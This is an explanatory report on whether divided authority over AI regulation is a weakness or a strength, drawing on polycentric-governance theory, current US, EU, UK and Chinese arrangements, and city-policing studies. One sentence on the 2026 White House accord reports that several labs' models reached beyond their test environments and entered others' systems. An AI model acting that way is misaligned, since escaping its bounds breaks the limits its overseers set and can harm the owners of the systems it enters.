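# Is fragmented regulatory authority over AI a weakness or a strength?

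## One authority or many: the argument that began with cities

Authority is fragmented when several bodies each hold part of the power to make or enforce rules on one subject. Authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is split among national agencies, American state governments, regulators of single sectors such as banking or medicine, the European Union and international bodies, and none of them has the final say on the whole. Some people see this as a defect and want one body in charge, while others see it as protection against the errors of any one body. The word "fragmented" often implies criticism, but this report uses it neutrally.

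Political scientists and economists have debated the choice between one authority and many for more than sixty years, mostly with cities in mind. American metropolitan areas usually divide authority among a central city, its suburbs, one or more counties, special districts (public bodies that usually supply a single service, such as water), and state and federal agencies. Much of the vocabulary for discussing divided authority in general comes from this debate. The debate also produced evidence, because some cities merged with their neighbours and others did not.

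### The case for one metropolitan government

Reformers wanted to consolidate an area's many governments into one. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), the published version of her Nobel lecture in economics, Elinor Ostrom named William Anderson and Edward Weidner, Luther Gulick and H. Paul Friesema among the scholars who recommended this between 1950 and 1966. They expected a single government to bring order to a "chaotic" structure, raise efficiency and limit conflict among governments.

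The reformers inferred from overlapping jurisdictions that agencies were duplicating one another's services, which they considered wasteful. They also thought that when every government acted for its own residents, nobody could deal with the problems of the whole area. Behind these objections was an older worry that dividing authority weakens responsibility, because each body that could have prevented a failure can blame the others. In *The Eclipse of Federalism*, Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband and collaborator, quoted Woodrow Wilson, who wrote in 1885 that "the more authority is divided the more irresponsible it becomes".

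This account of the argument comes largely from its opponents, who had little reason to present it at full strength. One of their intellectual heirs has since conceded much of Wilson's point. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, granted that citizens who face many authorities may struggle to find out which official to blame for a bad result, which makes poor performers harder to remove from office. He also acknowledged the effort it takes citizens to organise anything across so many bodies. Followers of the Ostroms expect better services to make up for both drawbacks more often than one might think, he wrote, but this is a prediction that needs evidence.

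### The reply of 1961

The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout wrote the reply that gave the dispute its lasting shape. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) began with the reformers' diagnosis, quoting stock phrases such as "too many governments and not enough government" and "organized chaos". They called the proposed cure Gargantua, a name they borrowed from the political scientist Robert Wood. They then disputed the diagnosis, arguing that anyone who wanted to call the existing arrangement pathological should first study how it worked.

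Their term for what such a study might find was a polycentric political system, one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. To form a system, the centres also have to take account of one another, by competing, by making contracts and joint arrangements, or by taking their conflicts to a central mechanism that can settle them. The three authors treated it as a question of fact whether the governments of a particular area did so. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, later defined the opposite, a monocentric system, as one in which a single office or decision-making structure holds the final authority to settle, enforce and change the law. He added that real systems mix the two, and that a mainly monocentric one may have polycentric parts.

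Ostrom argued that overlap between agencies is not necessarily wasteful, because two agencies in the same territory may offer similar services that differ in detail and serve different groups of people. His example was the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which works in the same places as state and local police but does not necessarily duplicate their work. The example does not prove that overlap is cheap, and Ostrom claimed only that nobody had grounds to assume in advance that many governments would be less efficient than one.

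Most of the 1961 argument concerned scale. Governments supply public goods, such as clean air and fire protection, which a seller cannot easily withhold from people who refuse to pay. Some of these goods serve a neighbourhood, as a playground does, and others serve a whole country, as national defence does, so no single boundary fits them all. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren doubted that the voters of a city of three million were the right people to plan a local playground. They granted that Gargantua would suit harbours, airports, mass transit and imported water, but they expected trouble with small matters because every request would have to travel through a long hierarchy. Residents might wait two or three years for a better sidewalk even when they were paying for it themselves.

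The three held that different services need bodies of different sizes, so they were not defending small governments against large ones. They doubted that one big government would serve its neighbourhoods any more easily than many small ones would serve the region. Their paper, subtitled "A Theoretical Inquiry", used Los Angeles as an illustration and did not systematically compare divided areas with merged ones. Research on police departments and on cities that merged came later.

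### The conditions for division to work

Much of the 1961 argument rests on a distinction between provision, which is deciding on a public service and paying for it, and production, which is carrying it out. A town council that wants fewer mosquitoes has to decide for everybody and collect the money from everybody, since no household can buy a mosquito-free street for itself. But the council can hire a private firm or another government to do the spraying.

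When one body decides which services to provide and another produces them, the first can be small while the second is large enough to work efficiently. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, Los Angeles County expanded its sale of municipal services, and newly formed cities bought what they wanted from the county, from neighbouring cities or from private contractors. The county sold police protection by the patrol car, at a set price for one car on continuous patrol and its support services. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren warned that officials who cannot measure what they buy have trouble telling a good contract from a bad one, and that vendors may then compete through side-payments. They added that a city that relies on contractors loses direct control over the workers, and perhaps some of the knowledge of local affairs that its own employees would have passed on.

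Spillovers, the harms or benefits of one jurisdiction's choices that fall on people outside it, are a harder problem for a divided system. If a city discharges its sewage just below its own boundary, the sewage reaches people downstream who have no vote in the city. Competition among governments, which can be healthy when each one's choices affect only its own residents, makes this problem worse. A town that enforces pollution rules alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each town excuses its own inaction by pointing to the next. Much of what a regulator of AI might want to control resembles the sewage more than a local service such as a playground, because people far from a company's home jurisdiction can use its product or suffer from it.

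Division therefore works only under certain conditions, and in 1972 Ostrom restated three that he considered necessary for efficiency. Units of government must match the scale of the effects of each public good. They must cooperate on joint activities that benefit them all. There must also be some further arrangement to settle conflicts among them.

Pasadena, in Southern California, suffered severe smog, but the polluted air covered a far larger area than the city, and no other city in the region could control it either. Counties formed air pollution control districts, but those were still too small, and the state government took on more and more of the task. Requiring an authority's area to match the problem's can therefore shift power to higher levels of government as well as lower ones.

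Communities cooperated easily when costs and benefits fell evenly. Towns signed mutual-aid agreements for large fires, for example, because any of them might have the next one. Cooperation was much harder when one community wanted a common service more than its neighbour did and the neighbour would not pay what others considered its fair share. For such cases, the 1961 paper called for governmental arrangements covering all the communities involved, with sanctions if necessary.

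Water was the main source of conflict. Cities that pumped from the same underground basins sued each other, and judges ended up setting many of the region's basic policies for administering water. The lawsuits did not increase the supply. Los Angeles built an aqueduct on its own initiative and made adjoining areas merge with it to get a share of the water, which provoked enough opposition to block any further project on those terms. To bring in water from the Colorado River, the cities negotiated on neutral ground, through the League of California Cities. They created the Metropolitan Water District, which supplied the region without requiring them to merge into a regional government.

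These settlements also had drawbacks. An appeal to a higher government shifts control to that government and lets unrelated interests into a local dispute. Informal bargaining among equals avoids this, but it requires near-unanimous agreement, and officials tend to conduct it in secret.

Courts and agreed procedures go beyond mutual adjustment. Michael Polanyi, who as far as Ostrom knew was the first to use the word "polycentricity", had described an order in which many independent elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom now admitted that his 1961 paper had "seriously neglected" the rules. A superior in a single metropolitan government can order two quarrelling departments to stop, but independent governments have no such superior. The rules must bind the governments themselves, and somebody must be able to enforce them against officials who have power of their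 own.

Ostrom looked for the answer in the American constitution, which provides for bodies that can check one another, independent courts, and citizens' right to take officials before a judge. That is a reasonable answer for cities and states that share a constitution. But outside unions such as the EU, countries that regulate AI separately mostly have no such court in common, so the case for dividing authority is incomplete when applied to them.

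Later writers did not settle on one meaning of "polycentric" either. McGinnis drew a definition from the school's many descriptions and built good results into it, including efficiencies of scale and a secure basis for self-government. He treated this as an ideal and listed six ways in which real systems fall short, among them inequity, complexity and failures of coordination. But a definition that includes success can't be used to test whether divided authority works, because a divided system that performs badly no longer counts as polycentric. The simpler definition is safer. It calls a system polycentric if it has many formally independent centres of decision that take account of one another under shared rules, and it leaves the system's performance to be judged separately.

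### Three questions inside one word

"Fragmented" also covers several choices that a legislature can make separately. The law professors Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman distinguish three of them in their article *Functional Government in 3-D* (2014), and they use the same framework in their book *Reorganizing Government* (2019). Authority can be more or less centralised, the bodies that hold it can have overlapping or distinct tasks to varying degrees, and those bodies can coordinate closely, loosely or not at all.

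Their cautionary example is a plan of President Obama's from 2012 to merge six business and trade agencies into one department. The complaint was overlap and poor coordination. The remedy was centralisation, which need not cure either, and the four divisions of the new department looked likely to overlap with one another. Congress could have redrawn the duties of the existing agencies, or required them to coordinate, without merging anything. (The bill never came to a vote.)

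Authority can be decentralised across levels of government, from the city to the nation, or among several agencies at one level. The need for specialist knowledge and room for experiment can be a reason to do either. Fit with local conditions and closeness to voters are reasons to give authority to lower levels of government, but splitting a subject among four agencies in the same capital does little to achieve them.

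Overlap means that two or more bodies hold authority over the same conduct. Camacho and Glicksman count two bodies as overlapping only if they also perform the same function, such as setting standards or enforcing them. New York and Los Angeles both regulate land use, but they don't overlap because no plot of land falls under both. One American immigration agency handles asylum and naturalisation while another enforces the law at the border, so their authority overlaps little even though both deal with immigration. Federal and state officials do overlap when both can enforce the same pollution requirements.

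A gap is conduct over which no regulator has authority, or on which none acts. Gaps can occur even where regulators' authority overlaps. The legal scholar William Buzbee, whose work Camacho and Glicksman discuss, described a "regulatory commons" in which several regulators could deal with a problem but none does, because each assumes or hopes that another will. Other scholars expect a second regulator to step in where the first has failed. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one occurs depends on the regulators' incentives.

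Federal law can centralise authority while either reducing or increasing overlap between regulators. If Congress preempts (displaces) state law by setting a ceiling that states may not exceed, authority becomes more centralised and overlap shrinks. If a new federal agency sets a floor that states may exceed, authority also becomes more centralised, but overlap grows because federal and state officials now regulate the same conduct. A demand for "a national standard" is therefore ambiguous until somebody specifies a ceiling or a floor.

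Agencies can coordinate even when their tasks don't overlap. One agency might control asbestos from factory chimneys and another the asbestos in brake linings. They could agree on one acceptable level of risk, or share research and then decide separately. Coordination ranges from telling another agency what one has done to giving it a veto. More coordination is not always better. If every agency must consent, any one of them can block the rest, and agencies that work closely together may stop questioning each other.

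In *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the same two professors applied all three questions to a dispute over car emissions standards. The Clean Air Act barred states from setting their own tailpipe standards for new cars, but let California apply to the federal Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver to set stricter ones, which other states could then copy. That arrangement was decentralised and overlapping, and it was coordinated through federal approval. In 2019 the Trump administration revoked the waiver for greenhouse gases, arguing that a second set of standards raised manufacturers' costs. Camacho and Glicksman accepted that overlap can cost firms money, but objected that the revocation also gave up California's experiments and the protection its standards offered if federal ones proved too weak. They sided with California, but acknowledged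 that people with other priorities might not, and that an arrangement good for setting standards might be bad for other government tasks.

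## Who regulates AI now

A government has four main powers over an AI company: it can write rules for it, inspect its work, fine it, or order it to stop. In the United States, different bodies hold the first three powers, and no agency has a general power to order a company to stop. The European Commission has strong powers over general-purpose models but leaves most uses of AI to national authorities. British regulators mainly use powers that Parliament gave them for other purposes. In China, several ministries share all four powers and answer to the same party leadership.

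### Writing the rules

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so federal agencies rely on older statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices whether or not they contain AI. In June 2026 President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. His executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on existing statutes against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, since a president cannot create new crimes. States also write their own AI laws, some aimed at frontier developers.

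Six companies have also agreed to voluntary rules. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all this. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that get into other people's computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported that their models reached beyond test environments.

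The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalized industry self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act of 2024. It makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the sole supervisor of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission could therefore supervise a company's model while national authorities supervise a product the same company builds on it.

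In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing this through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act. It asked for sole authority over an AI system when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under that proposal, the Commission would oversee OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would still oversee a bank's credit-scoring tool built on OpenAI's model. The Omnibus became law in July 2026, after the European Parliament and the member states amended it. It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. National authorities therefore have little to enforce yet on high-risk uses, the area the Act mainly left to them.

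The British government decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. Ofcom deals with online safety, the Financial Conduct Authority with financial firms, and separate agencies with personal data and medical devices. Each can apply its own rules to AI within its field, but none is specifically responsible for the training of large models.

In China, seven central bodies jointly issued the interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration led the group, which also included the ministries for industry, public security, education, and science and technology. The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping.

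### Looking inside a company

The American government tests frontier models only with the developers' consent. Its civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through agreements with companies and cannot require them to provide a model. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

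Trump's June order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, the central role in judging AI models' hacking abilities. Several departments were to design a classified test of those abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The departments had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the order does not mention NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the order's terms, this part cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit.

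In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the scheme voluntary in form but judged that it built "significant institutional architecture". By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for federal review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit watchdog has since sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

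In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposed that research centres which already do classified work for the Defense Department assess the models first, that federal agencies keep the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Liu conceded that an extra assessment would take time and money, but these centres already have the staff and secure buildings. Her proposal would divide one narrow task between two bodies without giving either a new field to regulate.

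The accord adds inspectors whom the companies hire themselves. On 3 December 2026, a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed deadlines with the six signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work. The commitment on boards is even looser. According to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

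Regulators elsewhere can require more of AI companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. Chinese providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. In Britain the data protection regulator can demand information about the use of personal data, but the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, needs the companies' consent, as CAISI does.

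### Fines and orders to stop

American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive act. It first obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, their core allegation was that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while hurrying its safety testing, a claim they could bring without a law about AI.

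The Justice Department can prosecute crimes and bring civil cases. In November it set up a task force to coordinate its AI cases and serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

No federal agency has a general power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Four nonprofits have therefore asked a court to freeze frontier development, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business and citing the danger of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A judge can order a company to stop only if the plaintiffs first show that the law gives them a claim.

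The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. These powers cover models on the EU market, so they may not apply to a model that an American company keeps for its own research. National authorities can fine companies up to 7 per cent of turnover for uses that the AI Act prohibits.

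British regulators can impose large fines within their own fields. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking online safety law, and it can ask a court to block access to a service. China intervenes earlier, requiring any provider whose chatbot could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can also suspend a service that breaks the rules.

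### The four systems on three dimensions

Camacho and Glicksman's questions about centralisation, overlap and coordination get different answers in each system.

| System | Centralisation | Overlap | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low: many federal agencies and fifty states hold authority | High in enforcement: the FTC and state attorneys general can sue over the same marketing | Loose: task forces link federal agencies, but only Congress or the courts can settle a dispute with a state |
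| European Union | High for general-purpose models, lower for most other uses | Limited: the AI Act assigns most subjects to one supervisor, but data protection authorities can act on the same product | Close: a board of member states' representatives works with the Commission |
| United Kingdom | National, but split by sector | Moderate: data protection law applies in every sector | Mostly voluntary, through a forum of four regulators |
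| China | High: one party leadership has the final say | High: several ministries can inspect one service | By direction from above |

China has many regulators but is still mainly monocentric in Vincent Ostrom's sense, because one leadership can overrule them all. The number of agencies therefore doesn't show how far a country has divided its authority. The EU is harder to classify. In *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, Decker treats the EU's AI Board as a polycentric system inside a larger structure and argues that it could make regulation more responsive. This is a prediction based on a preliminary map of the actors and their relationships, not a finding about the board's results.

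### The order against state AI laws

The main American dispute about dividing authority over AI concerns the states. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which aims to replace differing state laws with one national policy. Trump told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws were to lose access to a federal broadband programme's leftover money for purposes other than building networks. Trump also asked the FTC for a statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws, and his advisers for a bill that would override them.

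The proposed bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, on most aspects of data centres and computing infrastructure, and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the litigation task force may still challenge a child-safety law if it finds legal grounds.

An executive order directs the executive branch but cannot repeal a state law. Overriding a state law requires Congress to pass a preempting statute, an agency to issue a valid rule under powers Congress gave it, or a court to find that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14365* says that the order did not overturn any existing or proposed state AI law.

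In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress had not enacted such a standard by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a draft statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. No court had ruled on that theory or on the Justice Department's challenge to the Colorado act.

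The order's supporters can point to Colorado as evidence that a lawsuit can change a state's law without a judgment. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump signed the order, and xAI, a private company, was also suing. The federal suit may have hastened the change, but nobody can say how much of it the order caused.

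### Uniform rules or state rules

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints about state laws. It says that differing rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination; and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The complaints about compliance and borders are arguments against dividing authority, and the one about borders resembles the spillovers that troubled metropolitan reformers. The complaint about bias is about the content of Colorado's law and would apply equally to an identical federal law.

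Some companies want uniform rules too. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws and for voluntary cooperation between companies and the federal government. The White House framework of 2026 would preempt state laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). If Congress did this without giving an existing agency new powers, some of the states' authority would disappear instead of passing to a federal agency.

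The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed each of these steps. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no such authority either. Neither argument would apply to an act of Congress. EPIC went further in objecting to the White House framework, which it called "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". A federal floor would not automatically meet that objection, because someone would still have to judge which state laws protect people better. The leading House bill is under revision to include such a floor.

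Some state officials support federal regulation of AI. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive federal framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The White House is also asking for national rules, but such rules could set either a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not.

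### One international body or a hundred

International authority over AI is decentralised, overlapping and weak. A 2025 study by Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them and little division of labour (cited in Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*). Many of these institutions issue non-binding principles, and membership is uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states belonged to none.

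China proposed another organisation, WAICO, in July 2025. Guey and colleagues used public documents to compare it with fourteen other institutions and instruments. Western-led bodies tended to admit states with shared values and focus on rights and safety, while WAICO would admit any state and focus on development. The EU's AI Act scored five and WAICO one on a five-point scale for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. So far WAICO has announced a purpose and a host city, Shanghai, but no means of making or enforcing rules.

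*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines whether one organisation should replace this assortment, drawing on the history of trade and environmental treaties. A single body can have great influence. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization. A single body also saves poorer countries and charities the cost of attending many forums. Separate regimes can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took a long time to correct this, but they did so by amending the protocol, without a merger.

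Central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, whereas a trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach 38 per cent among 125 parties. (The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property.) A central body can also be brittle, because it gives lobbyists a single target and its failure affects everything it oversees. Separate institutions fail as badly only if they all fail at once. But powerful states and companies can send people to every forum, so having many institutions does not guarantee that they are independent.

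Strict rules also put countries off joining. To let the United States into the Paris climate agreement, negotiators reduced the legal obligations on everyone. Cihon and colleagues expected the same difficulty with AI, since the states that lead in the technology may be the least willing to accept limits on it. They did not take a side. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation, and that meanwhile someone should monitor whether the existing institutions organise themselves. Their cases illustrate the possible drawbacks and benefits but do not measure how often each occurs.

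Other writers think the choice has already been made against a single body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that incompatible national and state rules are "not a failure", because people will govern AI mostly where they use it, in banks, laboratories, hospitals and city governments. The article sets aside chips and data centres, and its argument fits a bank's credit model better than a frontier model whose dangers could cross borders. Even if fragmentation lasts, that is not evidence that it works well.

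Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, gave a fuller defence in his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, where he argued that many institutions can experiment and learn from one another. In his review of the book, Chesterman found this "very glass-half full". He thought Maas paid too little attention to power. In his view, states control markets and infrastructure, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

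## What studies of divided city police forces found

Most claims about dividing authority over AI are still predictions, but researchers have measured how divided authority works in city policing. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University spent much of the 1970s comparing large and small police forces in the same metropolitan areas. National commissions were then recommending mergers. Some proposals would have cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 per cent, and others set minimums ranging from 10 to 50 full-time officers. None of the major recommendations cited any evidence, according to *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Elinor Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976).

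The beliefs behind these proposals could be tested. If large forces are better, people served by one should report better service than similar people served by a small force, or the same service should cost less.

### Similar neighbourhoods with different police

The team looked for neighbourhoods that were similar in housing, age, income, race and home ownership but had police forces of different sizes, because cities don't split or merge police forces for experiments. Interviewers asked residents about crimes they had suffered, how the police had responded and what they thought of the service.

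The first study took place in Indianapolis. The small cities of Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence bordered the area that the Indianapolis police covered. Each had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 police officers. There was talk of merging their forces into the Indianapolis force because they were presumed ineffective. For each small city, the researchers picked an adjacent neighbourhood that relied on the Indianapolis force, which had more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. All six areas were white and middle class, with single-family houses.

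In *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing*, Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977) reported that the large force did no better than any of the small ones on any measure. People in its neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often, and the police helped them less often, took longer to arrive and did less to follow up. These residents were also less likely to call their police outstanding.

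Costs were harder to compare. Indianapolis spent $21.33 a head on police across the whole city, while the small cities spent $12.76. But the team estimated that only about $10.72 a head went to the three Indianapolis neighbourhoods. By that estimate, the small cities spent about 19 per cent more on each resident and provided more service. The surveys did not measure the monetary value of quicker responses or prevented burglaries, so they can't show which forces were more efficient. It is also unclear whether the Indianapolis police would have matched the small forces with another two dollars a head.

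The small forces also spent a larger share of their money on patrol and a smaller share on detectives and supervisors.

Colleagues repeated the design in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and Nashville, Tennessee. Again, residents with small forces reported less crime and more help. The police stopped residents at almost identical rates in each matched set of neighbourhoods, which suggests that the small forces did not win favour by being lenient with local people. In Grand Rapids the small forces also spent less per head, the clearest evidence on efficiency from these studies. The Nashville researchers did not look at costs.

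These early studies mostly covered white, middle-class areas. Critics of neighbourhood control predicted that a poor Black community with its own police would gain authority without the money to use it. Elinor Ostrom and Whitaker tested this in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* (1974) by comparing Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor Black villages near Chicago, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city.

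Each village had a few thousand people and spent about $40,000 a year on its police. The village of Phoenix had four full-time officers and fifteen part-timers, who earned $1.60 an hour, and both villages often lost their best officers to towns that paid more. Chicago had more than 12,500 officers and gave recruits 31 weeks of training. Yet residents of the city neighbourhoods reported no better results. About three quarters of people in both groups had not been victims of crime in the previous year, and about a quarter in both thought the police responded very rapidly. In the villages, 46 per cent of residents agreed that their police treated everyone equally, compared with 18 per cent in the city neighbourhoods.

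Chicago spent far more than the villages, but exactly how much more is uncertain. Ostrom and Whitaker estimated that the Chicago police spent over $500,000 on each of the three neighbourhoods, about 14 times each village's budget. Whitaker and colleagues later described this as 14 times as much per head, which would be right only if the neighbourhoods and villages had similar populations. The village budgets also left out the investigations and laboratory work that the county sheriff did for the villages when they needed it. As a rough check, Chicago's whole police budget came to about $57 per city resident, against $8 to $11 in the villages. By this measure, Chicago spent five to seven times as much per resident, with no visible improvement.

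The two groups differed in more than size. All the villages' elected officials were Black, whereas in Chicago Black people made up about 40 per cent of the population and 20 per cent of the patrolmen. The answers about equal treatment may therefore reflect who controlled the police as much as how many officers there were. Supporters of community control would reply that such control was the purpose of having a separate force. Some samples were also small. The figures for how fast the police arrived, for example, came from 30 villagers and 44 city residents.

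The 1972 St. Louis study was broader, and its results were less consistent. Of its 44 neighbourhoods, nine had forces of ten or fewer full-time officers and 24 had forces of 11 to 76. The other 11 relied on St. Louis County's 436 officers or the city's 2,200. The table uses figures from Whitaker and colleagues to show how many neighbourhoods in each group did better than the study's average.

| Better than average on | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
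|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| Residents whom the police had helped | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Residents who knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| Belief that the police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| Rating of police work as outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Strong belief that the police are honest | 56% | 58% | 9% |
| Strong belief that the police treat all equally | 78% | 46% | 45% |

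Medium-sized forces did best on help, speed and overall rating, while the smallest did best on crime and equal treatment. The large forces did better on one measure, since fewer of their residents knew someone the police had mistreated. In her Nobel lecture, Elinor Ostrom said her team had not found a single large department that outperformed smaller ones on "multiple indicators". The St. Louis results are consistent with that claim, but some people would care more about mistreatment than about several of the other measures combined. The table counts neighbourhoods above and below an average without showing how far apart their scores were, and a single neighbourhood makes up 9 per cent of the last group.

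The smallest forces cost $7.20 to $20.56 per capita, medium-sized forces $12.78 to $36.87, and large forces $19.29 to $52.17. These ranges overlap, but they do not support the belief that a bigger force saves money.

A national comparison by Elinor Ostrom and Roger Parks gave the reformers slightly more support. It combined an existing survey made for a presidential commission with information about the 102 police departments that served the people surveyed. Larger jurisdictions tended to have poorer service and to spend more for the same level of service. But the effect of having many forces in one metropolitan area depended on how the researchers counted them. Areas with more forces per 100,000 people did well, while comparisons using the total number of forces gave some support for mergers, particularly on cost.

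### Why patrol and crime laboratories differ

A force of ten officers can hardly run its own crime laboratory, but critics often assumed that small forces were trying to supply such expensive services for themselves. To check this, the team mapped the police agencies of 80 metropolitan areas and divided their work into direct and auxiliary services. Direct services are those the police provide to the public, of which the study covered patrol, traffic control and criminal investigation. Auxiliary services are those the police use themselves, such as radio communications, training for recruits, cells for suspects awaiting trial and laboratory tests.

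The team drew the 80 areas at random from the 200 that lay within a single state and had fewer than 1.5 million people. In these areas, 1,454 agencies produced direct police services, with between 2 and 91 in each area. Few tried to do everything themselves. Ostrom and colleagues reported that 15 per cent trained their own recruits, 11 per cent ran their own cells and 8 per cent did laboratory analysis. For all 80 areas, 83 agencies did the laboratory work, and nearly half of them were state agencies.

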